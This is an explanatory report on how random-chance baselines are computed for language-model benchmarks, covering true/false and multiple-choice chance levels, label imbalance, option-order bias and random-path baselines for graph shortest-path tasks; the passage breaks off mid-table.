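# Random baselines in language model evaluation: how chance scores are computed and what a gap over chance shows about reasoning

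## What a random baseline is for

A random baseline is a procedure that answers a test by chance, under stated rules, so that researchers have something to compare a language model with. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what these models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. The most common score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

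Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing would score. A model that scores 60% on true/false questions has done only slightly better than guessing, which would score about 50%. If each question has four options, guessing would score about 25%, so 60% is far above chance.

*Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), from the European research network PASCAL, reports a contest on true/false questions in which most programs scored between 50% and 60%. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) gives a score of 61.53% on multiple-choice exam questions for Claude 3.5, an older Anthropic model. Claude's score is the larger achievement, even though the figures are similar, because most multiple-choice questions are harder to guess than true/false questions. A small LLaMA model scored 31.01% on the same exam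 questions, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The chance level is the random baseline's expected score on a given task and metric, meaning its average over very many runs. The gap over chance is the model's score minus the chance level, in percentage points. A model that scores 60% has a gap of 10 points on the true/false test and 35 points on the four-option test.

The chance level is easier to determine for fixed-choice tasks than for constructed-answer tasks. In a fixed-choice task, the model picks from a list, and the length of the list determines the chance level. In a constructed-answer task, the model has to produce the answer itself, such as a number, a sequence, a plan or a route. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish test of models that handle both images and text, uses a chance level of 0.5 for yes/no questions, 1/k for questions with k options,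 and 0 for open questions, on the grounds that random text will not match the reference answer exactly. Zero is reasonable for random text but less reasonable for guesses restricted to plausible answers. If the answer is known to be a whole number from 1 to 10, a random guess in that range will be right a tenth of the time, and a baseline that picks at random among the routes that exist will sometimes hit the shortest one. The chance level for a constructed-answer task therefore depends on how much information evaluators decide to give the random procedure.

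### The baseline as a null hypothesis

A null hypothesis is the default explanation that an experimenter tries to rule out. Here, it is that the model's answers carry no information about the questions. If that were true, the model's scores would scatter around the chance level, and the scatter would narrow as the test got longer. A score far outside that scatter makes the null hypothesis hard to believe, while one inside it fails to rule the hypothesis out but doesn't prove that the model guessed.

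The PASCAL contest tested programs on 800 pairs of short texts. For each pair, a program had to decide whether a reader could infer the second text from the first. Half the pairs were true and half false. The organisers calculated that an accuracy above 53.5% was better than chance at the 0.05 level, meaning that coin-flipping would get there less than one time in twenty. The threshold for the 0.01 level was 54.6%. A score of 60% on 800 such questions is very unlikely to be luck. The same score on ten true/false questions would be almost no evidence of skill, since coin-flipping would get six or more right about 38% of the time.

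*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark now known as MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The first row of the paper's main results is a random baseline of 25.0%. The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the largest scored 43.9%. The baseline shows that the smaller models did about as well as guessing, so their scores are not evidence that they knew about a quarter of the material. The largest model scored 18.9 points above chance.

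### Three claims that one score has to carry

People who report a score above chance usually want to conclude more than that the model wasn't guessing at random. They treat three claims as one, though each can be true when the next is false: that the score is unlikely to be luck, that the model uses information in the question, and that the model reasons.

Even when a score is too high to be luck, the model may have ignored the question, because test writers leave clues in the options. For example, the right option may simply be the more natural sentence. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) checked for this in Gopher, a DeepMind language model, by comparing it with a random baseline and an answer-only baseline, in which Gopher picked the option it rated most probable without seeing the question. On a well-made test, the answer-only score should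 be close to chance. If it is well above chance, some of the model's success doesn't depend on the question.

A program can use the question without reasoning about it. In the PASCAL contest, one program outside the official competition measured little more than how many words the two texts shared, and it scored 56.8%. That is well above the score needed for significance at the 0.01 level, and the program was clearly using the question. But counting shared words will fail on pairs like one of the organisers' printed examples, in which American Airlines lays off hundreds of flight attendants in the first text and recalls hundreds in the second. The words overlap, but the second text does not follow from the first. A run from Edinburgh and Leeds that included formal logical inference scored 56.3%. The two programs worked very differently but scored only half a point apart, so nobody could have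 used the gap over chance to identify which one included logical inference.

A model can also answer correctly from memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning from memorization, the near-exact retrieval of text a model has seen before, and notes that many items in well-known benchmarks require only a stored fact or definition. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions and asked models to restore it. Leading commercial models did so far more often than expected by chance, which suggests they had seen the questions before. In this case, a large gap over chance is a reason to doubt that the model worked out the answers.

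In this report, reasoning means reaching the answer by steps that would also work on new cases of the same problem. This definition is useful because researchers can test for reasoning by changing the case and checking whether the model still answers correctly. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) ran a similar test. Nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles but 50.7% on questions that only look like riddles and call for a literal answer. Whatever the models did on genuine riddles did not carry over to the look-alikes. It is debatable whether the look-alikes are cases of the same problem, and the definition does not settle this.

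Other definitions of reasoning differ, some considerably. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as structured transformation of the information given, which researchers mostly judge from a model's behaviour. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) defines it more broadly, as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge, including through quick intuitive judgments as well as formal logic. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and concluded that what researchers mean by the word is "not clear at all". Højer thinks that language models do not reason but turn a context into probabilities for the next piece of text, and that whatever looks like logic in the output reflects regularities in the training data. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite position.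 It argues that some reasoning consists of imitating principles of reasoning and does not require understanding, and that people also apply learned rules without knowing why they work.

The working definition above is closer to the second camp's view because it doesn't require understanding. But it also resembles Højer's proposal to measure whether a model's predictions stay the same when someone rewrites a question without changing its logic, which is close to asking whether the steps carry over. Højer would call a good result "inference" and add that it shows only how stable the model is, so a fair part of the disagreement is over the word "reasoning".

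### From school examinations to benchmarks

Educational testers dealt with guessing a century before anyone tested a language model. Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, traces single-response multiple-choice questions back to American schools, where Kelly used them in a reading test in 1916 and McCall proposed true/false examinations in 1920. McCall scored these by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, justifies this rule by explaining that someone who guesses every answer gets about half right, so subtracting the wrong answers leaves a score of about zero. It adds that most guessers will not score exactly zero, and recommends longer tests.

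Holzinger extended the rule in 1924 to questions with any number of options. With R right answers, W wrong answers and n options per question, the score is

S = R − W/(n − 1).

On questions with n options, a blind guesser gets one right for every n − 1 wrong on average, so we can estimate the number of lucky answers from the number of wrong ones. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the example of an examinee who gets 25 right and 12 wrong on a 50-question, five-option test and leaves 13 blank. The 12 wrong answers imply 15 guesses, 3 of them lucky, so the score drops from 25 to 22.

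Soon afterwards, Miller (1925), in *Formulas for Scoring Tests*, built a random baseline by hand, using shuffled cards to fill in parts of the Army Alpha, an American military intelligence examination. For one part, which had 16 questions with three options each, Miller numbered 48 cards, 16 for each option, shuffled them, drew 16, and marked the answers in the order drawn. The Army Alpha already used right minus wrong where there were two options, but elsewhere it counted only right answers. Miller put the chance score at 25 points, the bottom of the C− range. On another intelligence test of the time, chance marking earned 32 points, which corresponded to a mental age of 8.6 years in the published norms.

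The formula's weakness is its assumption that people either know an answer or guess blindly. Frary considers an examinee who can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the remaining three. On average, the examinee gets 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of the zero the formula is meant to give for guessing. Frary therefore thinks "correction for guessing" is a bad name, because the result does not estimate what the examinee would have scored without guessing. The Educational Testing Service's *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (1952) had already listed partial knowledge and the habit of favouring certain option positions among the things that undermine the formula.

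Large examinations have since moved away from penalties. College Board (2014) announced that, starting in spring 2016, the SAT, an American college entrance test, would no longer deduct points for wrong answers. Kanzow found 21 scoring methods in 258 sources and also recommends giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, provided that examiners account for the chance score when they set the pass mark.

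Researchers usually score language model benchmarks by counting right answers, with no deduction for wrong ones, and sometimes report the chance level alongside. If a model answers every question, correcting for guessing would not change its rank; it only rescales the scores so that chance is 0. But whether wrong answers lose points does affect how models behave when they can decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) looked at ten popular evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is always the better choice. It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 1/n, the chance of guessing right among n options, the deduction is 1/(n − 1), which is the same as Holzinger's penalty.

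### NLGraph

A 2023 benchmark of graph problems shows how much researchers have relied on the comparison with chance. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, called edges, like towns and the roads between them. A path is a sequence of edges that leads from one node to another. Edges can have weights, such as the lengths of the roads.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, generated random graphs, described them in ordinary sentences, and asked models questions about them. The full benchmark, NLGraph, has 29,370 problems of eight kinds. Some are fixed-choice, such as true/false questions about whether a path connects two nodes. Others need a constructed answer, such as the shortest path between two nodes and its total length. The random baseline is a coin flip for the true/false questions and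 a randomly chosen path between the two nodes for the shortest-path problems.

According to Wang and colleagues, comparing models with this baseline could indicate whether the models are "capable of performing graph reasoning instead of giving randomly generated answers". In their presentation slides, they make a more modest claim, that they include the random baseline only "for a fuller comparison".

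Wang and colleagues' main model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, averaged 84.73% on the path-or-no-path questions when the prompt included four worked examples, which is 34.73 points above the 50% chance level. They also report scores 37.33% to 57.82% above random on the true/false tasks, but the upper figure must be a mistake, since no score can be more than 50 points above a 50% chance level. It matches the gap on the easy shortest-path problems, where the model scored 63.89% and the random baseline 6.07%.

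From these results, Wang and colleagues concluded that the models were not answering at random and that they had preliminary graph reasoning abilities. The baseline supports the first conclusion well, but the second needs more evidence. As Wang and colleagues pointed out, a node with many edges comes up often in the description and is also more likely to have a path to any other node, so a model could do well by counting mentions instead of finding paths.

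## Chance on true/false and multiple-choice questions

A blind strategy is a way of answering without reading the question. Wang and colleagues used one, a coin flip, as their baseline for true/false questions. Others are to answer "true" every time, or to answer "true" more often than "false". Blind strategies can have very different expected scores on the same test.

### The expected score of a blind strategy

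Suppose every question on a test has the same m possible answers. Let pᵢ be the share of questions for which answer i is right, and qᵢ the probability that the strategy gives answer i. The strategy ignores the question, so its choice is independent of the right answer, and the probability that it gives answer i and is right is qᵢ × pᵢ. Adding this up over all the answers gives the expected accuracy:

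A = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₘpₘ.

Uniform guessing picks each of the m possible answers with probability 1/m. The expected accuracy A is then 1/m times the sum of the shares of questions with each right answer. Those shares add up to 1, so A = 1/m however the right answers are distributed. On true/false questions, a coin flip has an expected score of 50% whether half the statements are true or all of them are.

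If a model always gives the same answer, one of the q's is 1 and the rest are 0, so A is the share of questions for which that answer is correct. The best answer to repeat is therefore the most common correct answer. No blind strategy has a higher expected score, because A is a weighted average of these shares for all the possible answers, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

Proportional guessing chooses each answer as often as it is correct, so qᵢ = pᵢ and the expected accuracy A is the sum of the squared shares, Σpᵢ². If the labels are unevenly distributed, A is more than 1/m but less than the share of the most common label.

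On a true/false test where 70% of the statements are true, the expected scores are:

| Strategy | Probability of answering "true" | Calculation | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 50% |
| Always "true" | 1 | 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 | 70% |
| Proportional | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 | 58% |
| Always "false" | 0 | 0 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 | 30% |

With two answers, we can rewrite the formula as

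A = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½),

where p is the share of true statements and q the probability of answering "true". If either p or q is ½, the last term vanishes and A is 50%. A coin flip therefore scores 50% on a lopsided test, and a lopsided guesser scores 50% on a balanced test. Blind strategies gain or lose only when the test and the guesser both lean, upwards if they lean the same way and downwards if they lean opposite ways.

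Guessing by coin flip requires knowing only the possible answers. The best constant answer and proportional guessing also require knowing how often each answer is correct, which a test-taker usually doesn't know. But a model that happens to favor "yes" will beat a coin flip without understanding the questions if most of the correct answers are "yes". The constant-answer baseline is therefore best read as the highest expected score from blind answering, not as a typical guesser's score.

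### Two baselines in GraphOmni

*GraphOmni* (Xu, Jian and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 241,726 questions about graphs with 5 to 30 nodes. Four of its six tasks need a number or a sequence as the answer. The other two are yes/no questions about whether a graph contains a cycle (a route that returns to its starting point without using an edge twice) and whether a path connects two given nodes. The main results have a single "Random" column for all six tasks.

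For cycles, the figure in that column is 50.00% at every difficulty level. For connectivity, it is 67.49% on easy graphs, 70.75% on medium ones and 66.36% on hard ones. These connectivity figures are too high to come from coin flips. According to the appendix, a high proportion of the right answers were "True", so Xu and colleagues calculated the score from answering "True" to every question. This explanation appears in a passage about cycle detection, but it must apply to connectivity, because the cycle baseline is exactly 50%. The "random" baseline for connectivity is therefore the score for a constant answer, which means that a path existed in about two thirds of the easy questions.

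The choice between the two baselines changes what the scores seem to show. These are the results of five models on the easy connectivity questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap over a coin flip (50%) | Gap over always "True" (67.49%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 56.29% | +6.29 | −11.20 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 79.53% | +29.53 | +12.04 |
| Mistral (7B) | 79.90% | +29.90 | +12.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 88.10% | +38.10 | +20.61 |
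| Claude 3.5 | 98.38% | +48.38 | +30.89 |

Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, scored above the 50% expected from guessing but well below the 67.49% scored by a program that always answers "True". Xu and colleagues report a margin of ±8.58 points for Phi-4, based on how much its score varied between prompts, graph types and ways of writing the graph as text. The resulting range, about 48% to 65%, includes 50% but not 67.49%, so Phi-4's performance can fairly be described as about as good as guessing or as worse than a fixed answer.

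A model can score below the constant-answer baseline without doing worse than guessing. If 67.49% of the labels are true, guessing "true" 67.49% of the time scores 56.12% on average, which is almost exactly Phi-4's score. Phi-4 may have guessed this way, or it may have solved some questions and made systematic mistakes on others. We can't tell which from accuracy alone.

Knowing how often Phi-4 answered "true" would help more. Using that rate as q in the formula gives the score we would expect if Phi-4's answers were unrelated to the questions. If Phi-4 answered "true" half the time, its chance level would be 50%, and its score of 56.29% would be about 6 points above chance. If it answered "true" 90% of the time, its chance level would be 64%, and the same score would be about 8 points below chance.

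Mixing baselines also distorts comparisons between tasks. On easy graphs, Llama-3.1 scored 55.49% on cycles and 79.53% on connectivity. Its cycle score is 5.49 points above both the published baseline and a coin flip. Its connectivity score is 12.04 points above the published baseline but 29.53 points above a coin flip.

The real graphs that Xu and colleagues tested as a check, which describe social interactions and molecules, are an extreme case. They report that nearly all of these graphs were connected and contained at least one cycle, so answering "yes" every time would score close to 100% on both tasks. Claude 3.5 averaged 80.48% on the easy cycle questions, which is 30 points above a coin flip but lower than always answering "yes" would have scored.

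### Questions with different numbers of options

If the number of options varies, the chance level for uniform guessing is the average of 1/m over the questions, where m is the number of options for each question. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* uses this formula for its multiple-choice questions and gets 28%. LLaMA scored 31.01%, about 3 points above chance. Treating every question as having four options would lower the chance level to 25% and double the gap to about 6 points. Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, scored 21.94%, below chance.

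When questions have different numbers of options, the chance score is the average of the chances of guessing each question correctly. If half the questions have two options and half have four, a random guesser gets, on average, half of the first group and a quarter of the second right, or 37.5% overall. Dividing one by the average number of options, which is three, gives 33.3%, which is too low.

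Adjusting the chance score for questions with different numbers of options often changes it very little. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) used 3,842 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, 20 with three options and the rest with four. Those 20 questions raise the chance score from 25% to 25.04%.

Uneven labels matter much more. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned a database of 192 linguistic features into questions, such as whether a given language has one word for "hand" and "arm" or two. The questions have between 2 and 28 options, and the average accuracies were:

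| Baseline or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 23.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% |
| Commonest value of each feature | 53.9% |

All three models beat uniform guessing, but none came close to the constant-answer baseline. Arčon and colleagues conclude that the models know the dominant patterns across languages but not the finer distinctions. The scores cast doubt on the first half of that conclusion, since a model that knew only the dominant patterns could have scored 53.9% by always giving them. But this baseline is demanding. Its constant answer is set separately for each feature, so it requires knowing the most common value worldwide for each of the 192 features. A linguist might know many of these values, but someone guessing from the list of options would not.

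In most multiple-choice tests the options change with every question, so the only labels that repeat by design are letters such as B. But the wording of the answers can also repeat. In Mantha's training data, 64.5% of the questions shared their right answer with at least one other question, because the names of drugs and organs recur. Mantha added a baseline that ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often right in the training data. It scored 28.09%, about 3 points above uniform guessing. Mantha's first trained models scored about 33%, so the baseline matched more than a third of their gap over chance without using the questions.

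### Tests that mix question types

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) describes a benchmark on citation links between scientific papers. A model reads a long text containing papers and their reference lists, then decides whether a chain of citations links two papers, picks which one of four papers can be reached from a starting paper, or counts all the papers that can be reached from it. The random baseline guesses uniformly among the possible answers, which gives 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on four-option questions. In the counting questions, each group of connected papers has 100 to 250 members. The count excludes the starting paper, so the answer is one of the 151 whole numbers from 99 to 249, and the chance level is 1/151, or 0.66%.

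The benchmark draws each question's type at random with equal probability, so the chance level for the mix is

(1/3) × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/151) = 25.22%.

Tran and Saparov calculate this from the rules that generate the questions rather than from the actual questions, so the baseline is the same in every experiment even though the mix of question types varied. The 100 questions with the longest chains included 43 yes/no, 26 four-option and 31 counting questions. Uniform guessing on that set has an expected score of (43 × 0.5 + 26 × 0.25 + 31/151)/100, or 28.2%, which is 3 points above the published baseline. Another set of 100 had only 28 yes/no questions, and its chance level is 23.7%.

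Uniform guessing also doesn't show how well a constant answer could score. In one experiment, Tran and Saparov fixed the size of the groups at 100 papers, so the right answer to every counting question was 99. Uniform guessing among 151 numbers has an expected score of 0.66%, while answering 99 every time would score 100%. The 0.66% baseline is the more sensible comparison only because the models had no way of knowing that the answer was always 99.

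A pooled score can be above the pooled chance level even if the model is at chance on one of the tasks. On the 100 questions with the longest chains, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna got 34% right. It got 22 of the 43 yes/no questions right, the same number it would get by answering "no" every time, and none of the counting questions. Its whole advantage over chance came from the four-option questions. Pooling can also make a real success on one task look small. A model that got 20% of the counting questions right would score about thirty times the chance level on that task, but this would add less than 7 points to an equally weighted average.

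The mix of question types can also differ between subjects in the same examination. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) calculates chance levels for Vietnam's 2025 school-leaving examination, which combines multiple-choice questions, groups of four true/false statements and, in some subjects, a third part in which guessing earns nothing. Chance ranges from 19.75% of the marks in mathematics, where the third part is large, to 27.25% in subjects without it. The same mark can therefore be further above chance in one subject than in another.

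On the true/false groups, a constant answer can also beat random guessing because some answer patterns appear in the official key more often than others. Four statements have 16 possible answer patterns, so uniform guessing gets all four right 6.25% of the time. The most common pattern in the key was right 14.5% of the time, so repeating it for every group would get more than twice as many groups completely right as uniform guessing.

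### Balancing labels and shuffling options

Test designers can give all blind strategies the same expected score by making each answer correct equally often. Each pᵢ is then 1/m, so the formula gives 1/m whatever the q's are. A model can't raise its expected score by always saying "yes" or by blindly picking D on half the questions.

Tran and Saparov balance the answers by assigning "yes" and "no" labels in pairs, in random order within each pair, and by spreading the correct options over A, B, C and D in groups of four. They also include two separate groups of papers in every yes/no question, so that "yes" and "no" questions differ only in whether the target is in the same group as the starting paper. Otherwise, a model might have told them apart by counting groups, even with balanced labels.

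Balancing the labels stops a model's preference for certain answers from raising its score on average, but it doesn't remove the preference. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about scientific papers that chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times on a 50-question test. Its accuracy of 84% didn't reveal this imbalance. The answer key was probably close to even, but with only 8 wrong answers, at least 14 of the 22 D's must have been right, so either the key contained more D's than other letters or nearly all the mistakes were D's. To reduce the effect of the preference, the system was asked each question three times with the options in different places, and the majority answer was used. On a separate set of questions, this raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.2%, a difference of two answers.

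Another check is to compare accuracy across the options. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark on the parts of molecules that antibodies attach to, spreads its right answers evenly across the options and reports accuracy for each option. It found no strong preference for any position. But it pooled the answers of nine models, and if one model favours A and another favours D, their preferences can cancel out.

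*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) proposes a more thorough method. It asks each question once for every position, moving the options so that each appears once in each position. A model that chooses the same option every time will choose each position once, so any unevenness in the positions chosen comes from the order of the options. The method also measures how often reordering the options changes which one the model chooses. The position counts alone don't show this, because the same unevenness can come from many changed answers that slightly favor a position or a few that strongly favor it, and changes in different directions can cancel out and leave the counts even.

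The evidence on how much option order matters is mixed. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling the options changed the average accuracy of two models by less than 1 point. In *SATA-BENCH* (2025), where models have to select every option that applies, all three models tested did worse after shuffling, and Claude 3 Haiku's rate of fully correct answers fell by 24 points. *SATA-BENCH* attributes this to patterns the models learned from training data with fixed orders. The small change in average accuracy in the clinical study doesn't show that answers to individual questions were stable, since a model could change many of its answers and still get the same number right.

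Balanced labels guarantee a chance level of 1/m only if every right answer is scored by the same rule. Xu and colleagues also asked whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every node exactly once, and made half the right answers "yes". But a "yes" counted only if the model also wrote out a valid cycle. Flipping a coin without producing a cycle scores 25%, because it earns credit only for half of the "no" questions, while always answering "no" scores 50%. Xu and colleagues describe the open models as close to random on this task, and Mistral did score 46.03% on medium graphs. However, it gave a valid cycle for 64.73% of the graphs that had one, which can't be explained by random yes/no guessing.

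Shuffling also leaves the wording of the options unchanged. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested whether models could answer legal multiple-choice questions from the options alone. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy when the right answer is in a given position equals the rate at which it picks that position. Those rates add up to 1, so its average accuracy across four positions is exactly 25%, whichever positions it prefers. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which was not distinguishable from chance. GPT-5.6 scored close to 50% wherever the right answer was, so it must have been using the content of the options, and shuffling would not have brought its accuracy down to 25%.

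## Random valid paths as a baseline for route-finding

For NLGraph's shortest-path questions, Wang and colleagues used a random baseline that "randomly selects a valid path", so its answer always connects the two nodes in the question along existing edges.

They scored answers in two ways. Exact match gives credit only for a shortest path. Partial credit gives a valid path 1/rank, where rank is one more than the number of shorter paths between the same two nodes, and gives an invalid path nothing. The shortest path therefore earns 1 and the second shortest earns 1/2.

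The phrase "randomly selects" fits several procedures, and their chance levels differ even on a graph with five nodes.

### Four ways to draw a path

None of these procedures visits a node twice. Without that restriction, a route could repeat a loop any number of times, and there would be infinitely many possible answers.

1. Even draw. The program starts at the first node and follows every edge to a node it has not yet visited, then every edge from there, and so on. It records a path each time it reaches the goal, and at a dead end it steps back and tries another edge. When the list is complete, it picks one path, with the same probability for each.
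2. Restarting walk. The program starts at the first node, chooses evenly among the neighbouring nodes it has not visited, moves there and repeats until it reaches the goal. If it gets stuck, it throws the walk away and starts again.
3. One-try walk. The program walks in the same way, but if it gets stuck, that counts as a wrong answer.
4. Random sequence. The program writes down the first node, then any selection of the other nodes in any order, then the goal. It chooses evenly among all such sequences and never checks whether the edges exist.

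Drawing evenly from all valid paths becomes impractical on large, dense graphs. If every pair of nodes has an edge, the number of paths between two nodes is 16 in a graph of 5 nodes, 109,601 in a graph of 10, and about 17 quadrillion in a graph of 20. A random walk takes little compute at any size, but it doesn't give every path the same chance, because a path that reaches the goal on the first move depends on one random choice, while a longer path usually depends on several.

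### A worked graph

Suppose a graph has five nodes, A to E, and seven edges: A–B with length 1, A–C with 4, A–D with 9, B–C with 2, B–D with 6, C–D with 1 and A–E with 1. The task is to find the shortest path from A to D. E is a dead end because its only edge leads back to A. There are five valid paths, and the table shows how likely each procedure is to produce each one.

| Path | Length | Rank | Even draw | Restarting walk | One-try walk | Random sequence |
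|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C–D | 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| A–C–D | 5 | 2 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| A–B–D | 7 | 3 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| A–D | 9 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| A–C–B–D | 12 | 5 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| No valid path | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 11/16 |
| Chance level, exact match | | | 20% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Chance level, partial credit | | | 45.7% | 42.2% | 31.7% | 14.3% |

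In the one-try walk, the first move goes to B, C, D or E with probability 1/4 each. Moving to D ends the walk at once, and moving to E ends it in failure. B and C each lead to two unvisited neighbours with equal probability, and every later move is forced, so each of the four remaining paths has probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The restarting walk discards the quarter of walks that end at E, which divides the other probabilities by 3/4.

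A random sequence from A to D can have none, one, two or all three of B, C and E in between, in any order, which gives 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16 sequences. Five of them are valid paths.

The partial-credit figures are the average credit over all outcomes. For the even draw, this is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 = 45.7%. More generally, if a graph has N valid paths of different lengths, the even draw's chance level is 1/N for exact match and (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N for partial credit.

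The walks do worse than the even draw here only because the path with the fewest edges, A–D, is long. If length were measured by the number of edges, A–D would be the right answer. The even draw would still score 20%, but the one-try walk would score 25% and the restarting walk 33.3%. The best guessing procedure therefore depends on how the benchmark measures length.

Even for random sequences, the chance level depends on how the program draws them. It could first choose how many nodes to put in the middle, from none to three, and then choose among the sequences of that size with equal probability. On the original graph, this lowers the chance level for exact match from 6.25% to 4.2% but raises it for partial credit from 14.3% to 18.2%, because the program gives the direct path A–D more often.

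### What the gap over a valid random path measures

To produce a valid path, a program or a model has to identify which edges exist and find a route along them to the goal. A baseline that always produces valid paths already does this part of the task, so a model's gap over it measures how well the model finds short routes among the valid ones.

On the worked graph, a model that reads every edge correctly and then gives any valid path, regardless of length, would score 20% on average. Its gap over the even draw would be zero, even though it never makes up an edge. Its gap over the random sequence would be nearly 14 points on exact match and 31 points with partial credit.

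A model can do much of the reasoning correctly and still score below chance with partial credit. For example, another model might work out the shortest path every time but write down a wrong node in 60% of its answers, which makes them invalid. It would score 40% on both metrics. That is 20 points above the even draw on exact match but almost 6 points below it with partial credit, because the model gets zero for each invalid answer, while the even draw always earns some credit.

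A high score is still evidence that a model can read the graph, since a path must be valid to be the shortest. The valid-path baseline leaves this ability out of the gap. Because random valid paths are harder to beat than random sequences, a large gap is more impressive, but a small one is harder to interpret.

### NLGraph's results from 2023

Wang and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a long-outdated model, on 180 easy and 200 hard shortest-path questions. The easy graphs have 5 to 10 nodes and the hard ones 11 to 20. They compared several ways of prompting the model. Chain-of-thought prompts include worked examples with the steps written out, while the zero-shot version has no examples and only encourages the model to reason step by step.

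| Method | Exact, easy | Exact, hard | Partial credit, easy | Partial credit, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid random path | 6.07% | 6.69% | 14.73% | 13.81% |
| Question alone | 29.40% | 21.00% | 46.00% | 26.76% |
| Five examples | 31.11% | 26.00% | 49.19% | 35.73% |
| Chain of thought | 63.89% | 29.50% | 76.84% | 35.79% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 8.89% | 7.50% | 62.39% | 43.95% |
| Chain of thought, five samples combined | 68.89% | 29.00% | 80.25% | 38.47% |

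With chain-of-thought prompting, the model found the shortest path on 115 of the 180 easy questions. The baseline would average about 11, so luck can't explain the result. On the hard questions, the model found 59 of 200, against about 13 for the baseline. Writing out the steps doubled the exact-match score on easy graphs but added only 3.5 points on hard ones, where it barely raised the partial-credit score.

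Wang and colleagues must have calculated their random baselines by averaging over repeated draws or computing the expected score. If they had drawn one path for each question, the number of correct answers would be a whole number, but 6.07% of 180 is 10.9 and 6.69% of 200 is 13.4.

It is less clear which procedure they used. The exact-match chance level is slightly higher on the hard graphs, although these have more nodes. An even draw on large, dense graphs would score close to zero, so either the hard graphs have few edges or the procedure favours short paths. If every easy graph had 16 valid paths, an even draw would score 6.25% on exact match, close to the published figure, but 21% with partial credit, well above the published 14.73%. This difference could arise if some graphs have very few paths and others very many.

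At least one baseline figure is wrong. The paper gives 17.81% as the baseline's average over the four columns, but the mean of the four figures is 10.33%. The gaps Wang and colleagues state elsewhere match the exact-match figures, so the mistake is in either the average or the partial-credit figures. Using the published average would shrink the average gap for chain-of-thought prompting from about 41 points to 34.

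The results for zero-shot chain of thought have a similar problem. The published average is 32.03%, but the four figures average 30.68%. More importantly, the two scores on easy questions can't both be right under the stated rules. If 8.89% of the answers are shortest paths, the other 91.11% can earn at most half credit each, so the partial-credit score can't be higher than 8.89 + 45.56 = 54.4%, but the published score is 62.39%. One possible explanation is that exact match also required the correct total length, which the question asks for, so a model could give the right path but fail because of an arithmetic mistake.

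On exact match, zero-shot chain of thought got 16 easy questions right, only about 5 more than the baseline would on average, so the model looks barely better than a random path. With partial credit, it scored almost 48 points above chance, which suggests that most of its answers were valid and short.

More recent systems do much better. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Shortest path on NLGraph easy* lists a score of 97.7% for GraphDC, a method from April 2026. The older scores beside it, 76.8% and 49.2%, match the 2023 partial-credit results, so GraphDC's score may use partial credit too. If so, the relevant chance level would be 14.73%, not 6.07%.

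### GraphOmni's shortest-path baseline

Xu and colleagues first gave the baseline for the same task in GraphOmni as approximately 0, then changed it to 50.00% at every difficulty level in a later version of the paper. Neither figure is the chance level for a valid random path. The table also includes a rough estimate for the fixed rule of answering with only the two nodes in the question.

| Model or baseline | Easy | Medium | Hard |
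|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | 31.18% | 19.89% | 12.21% |
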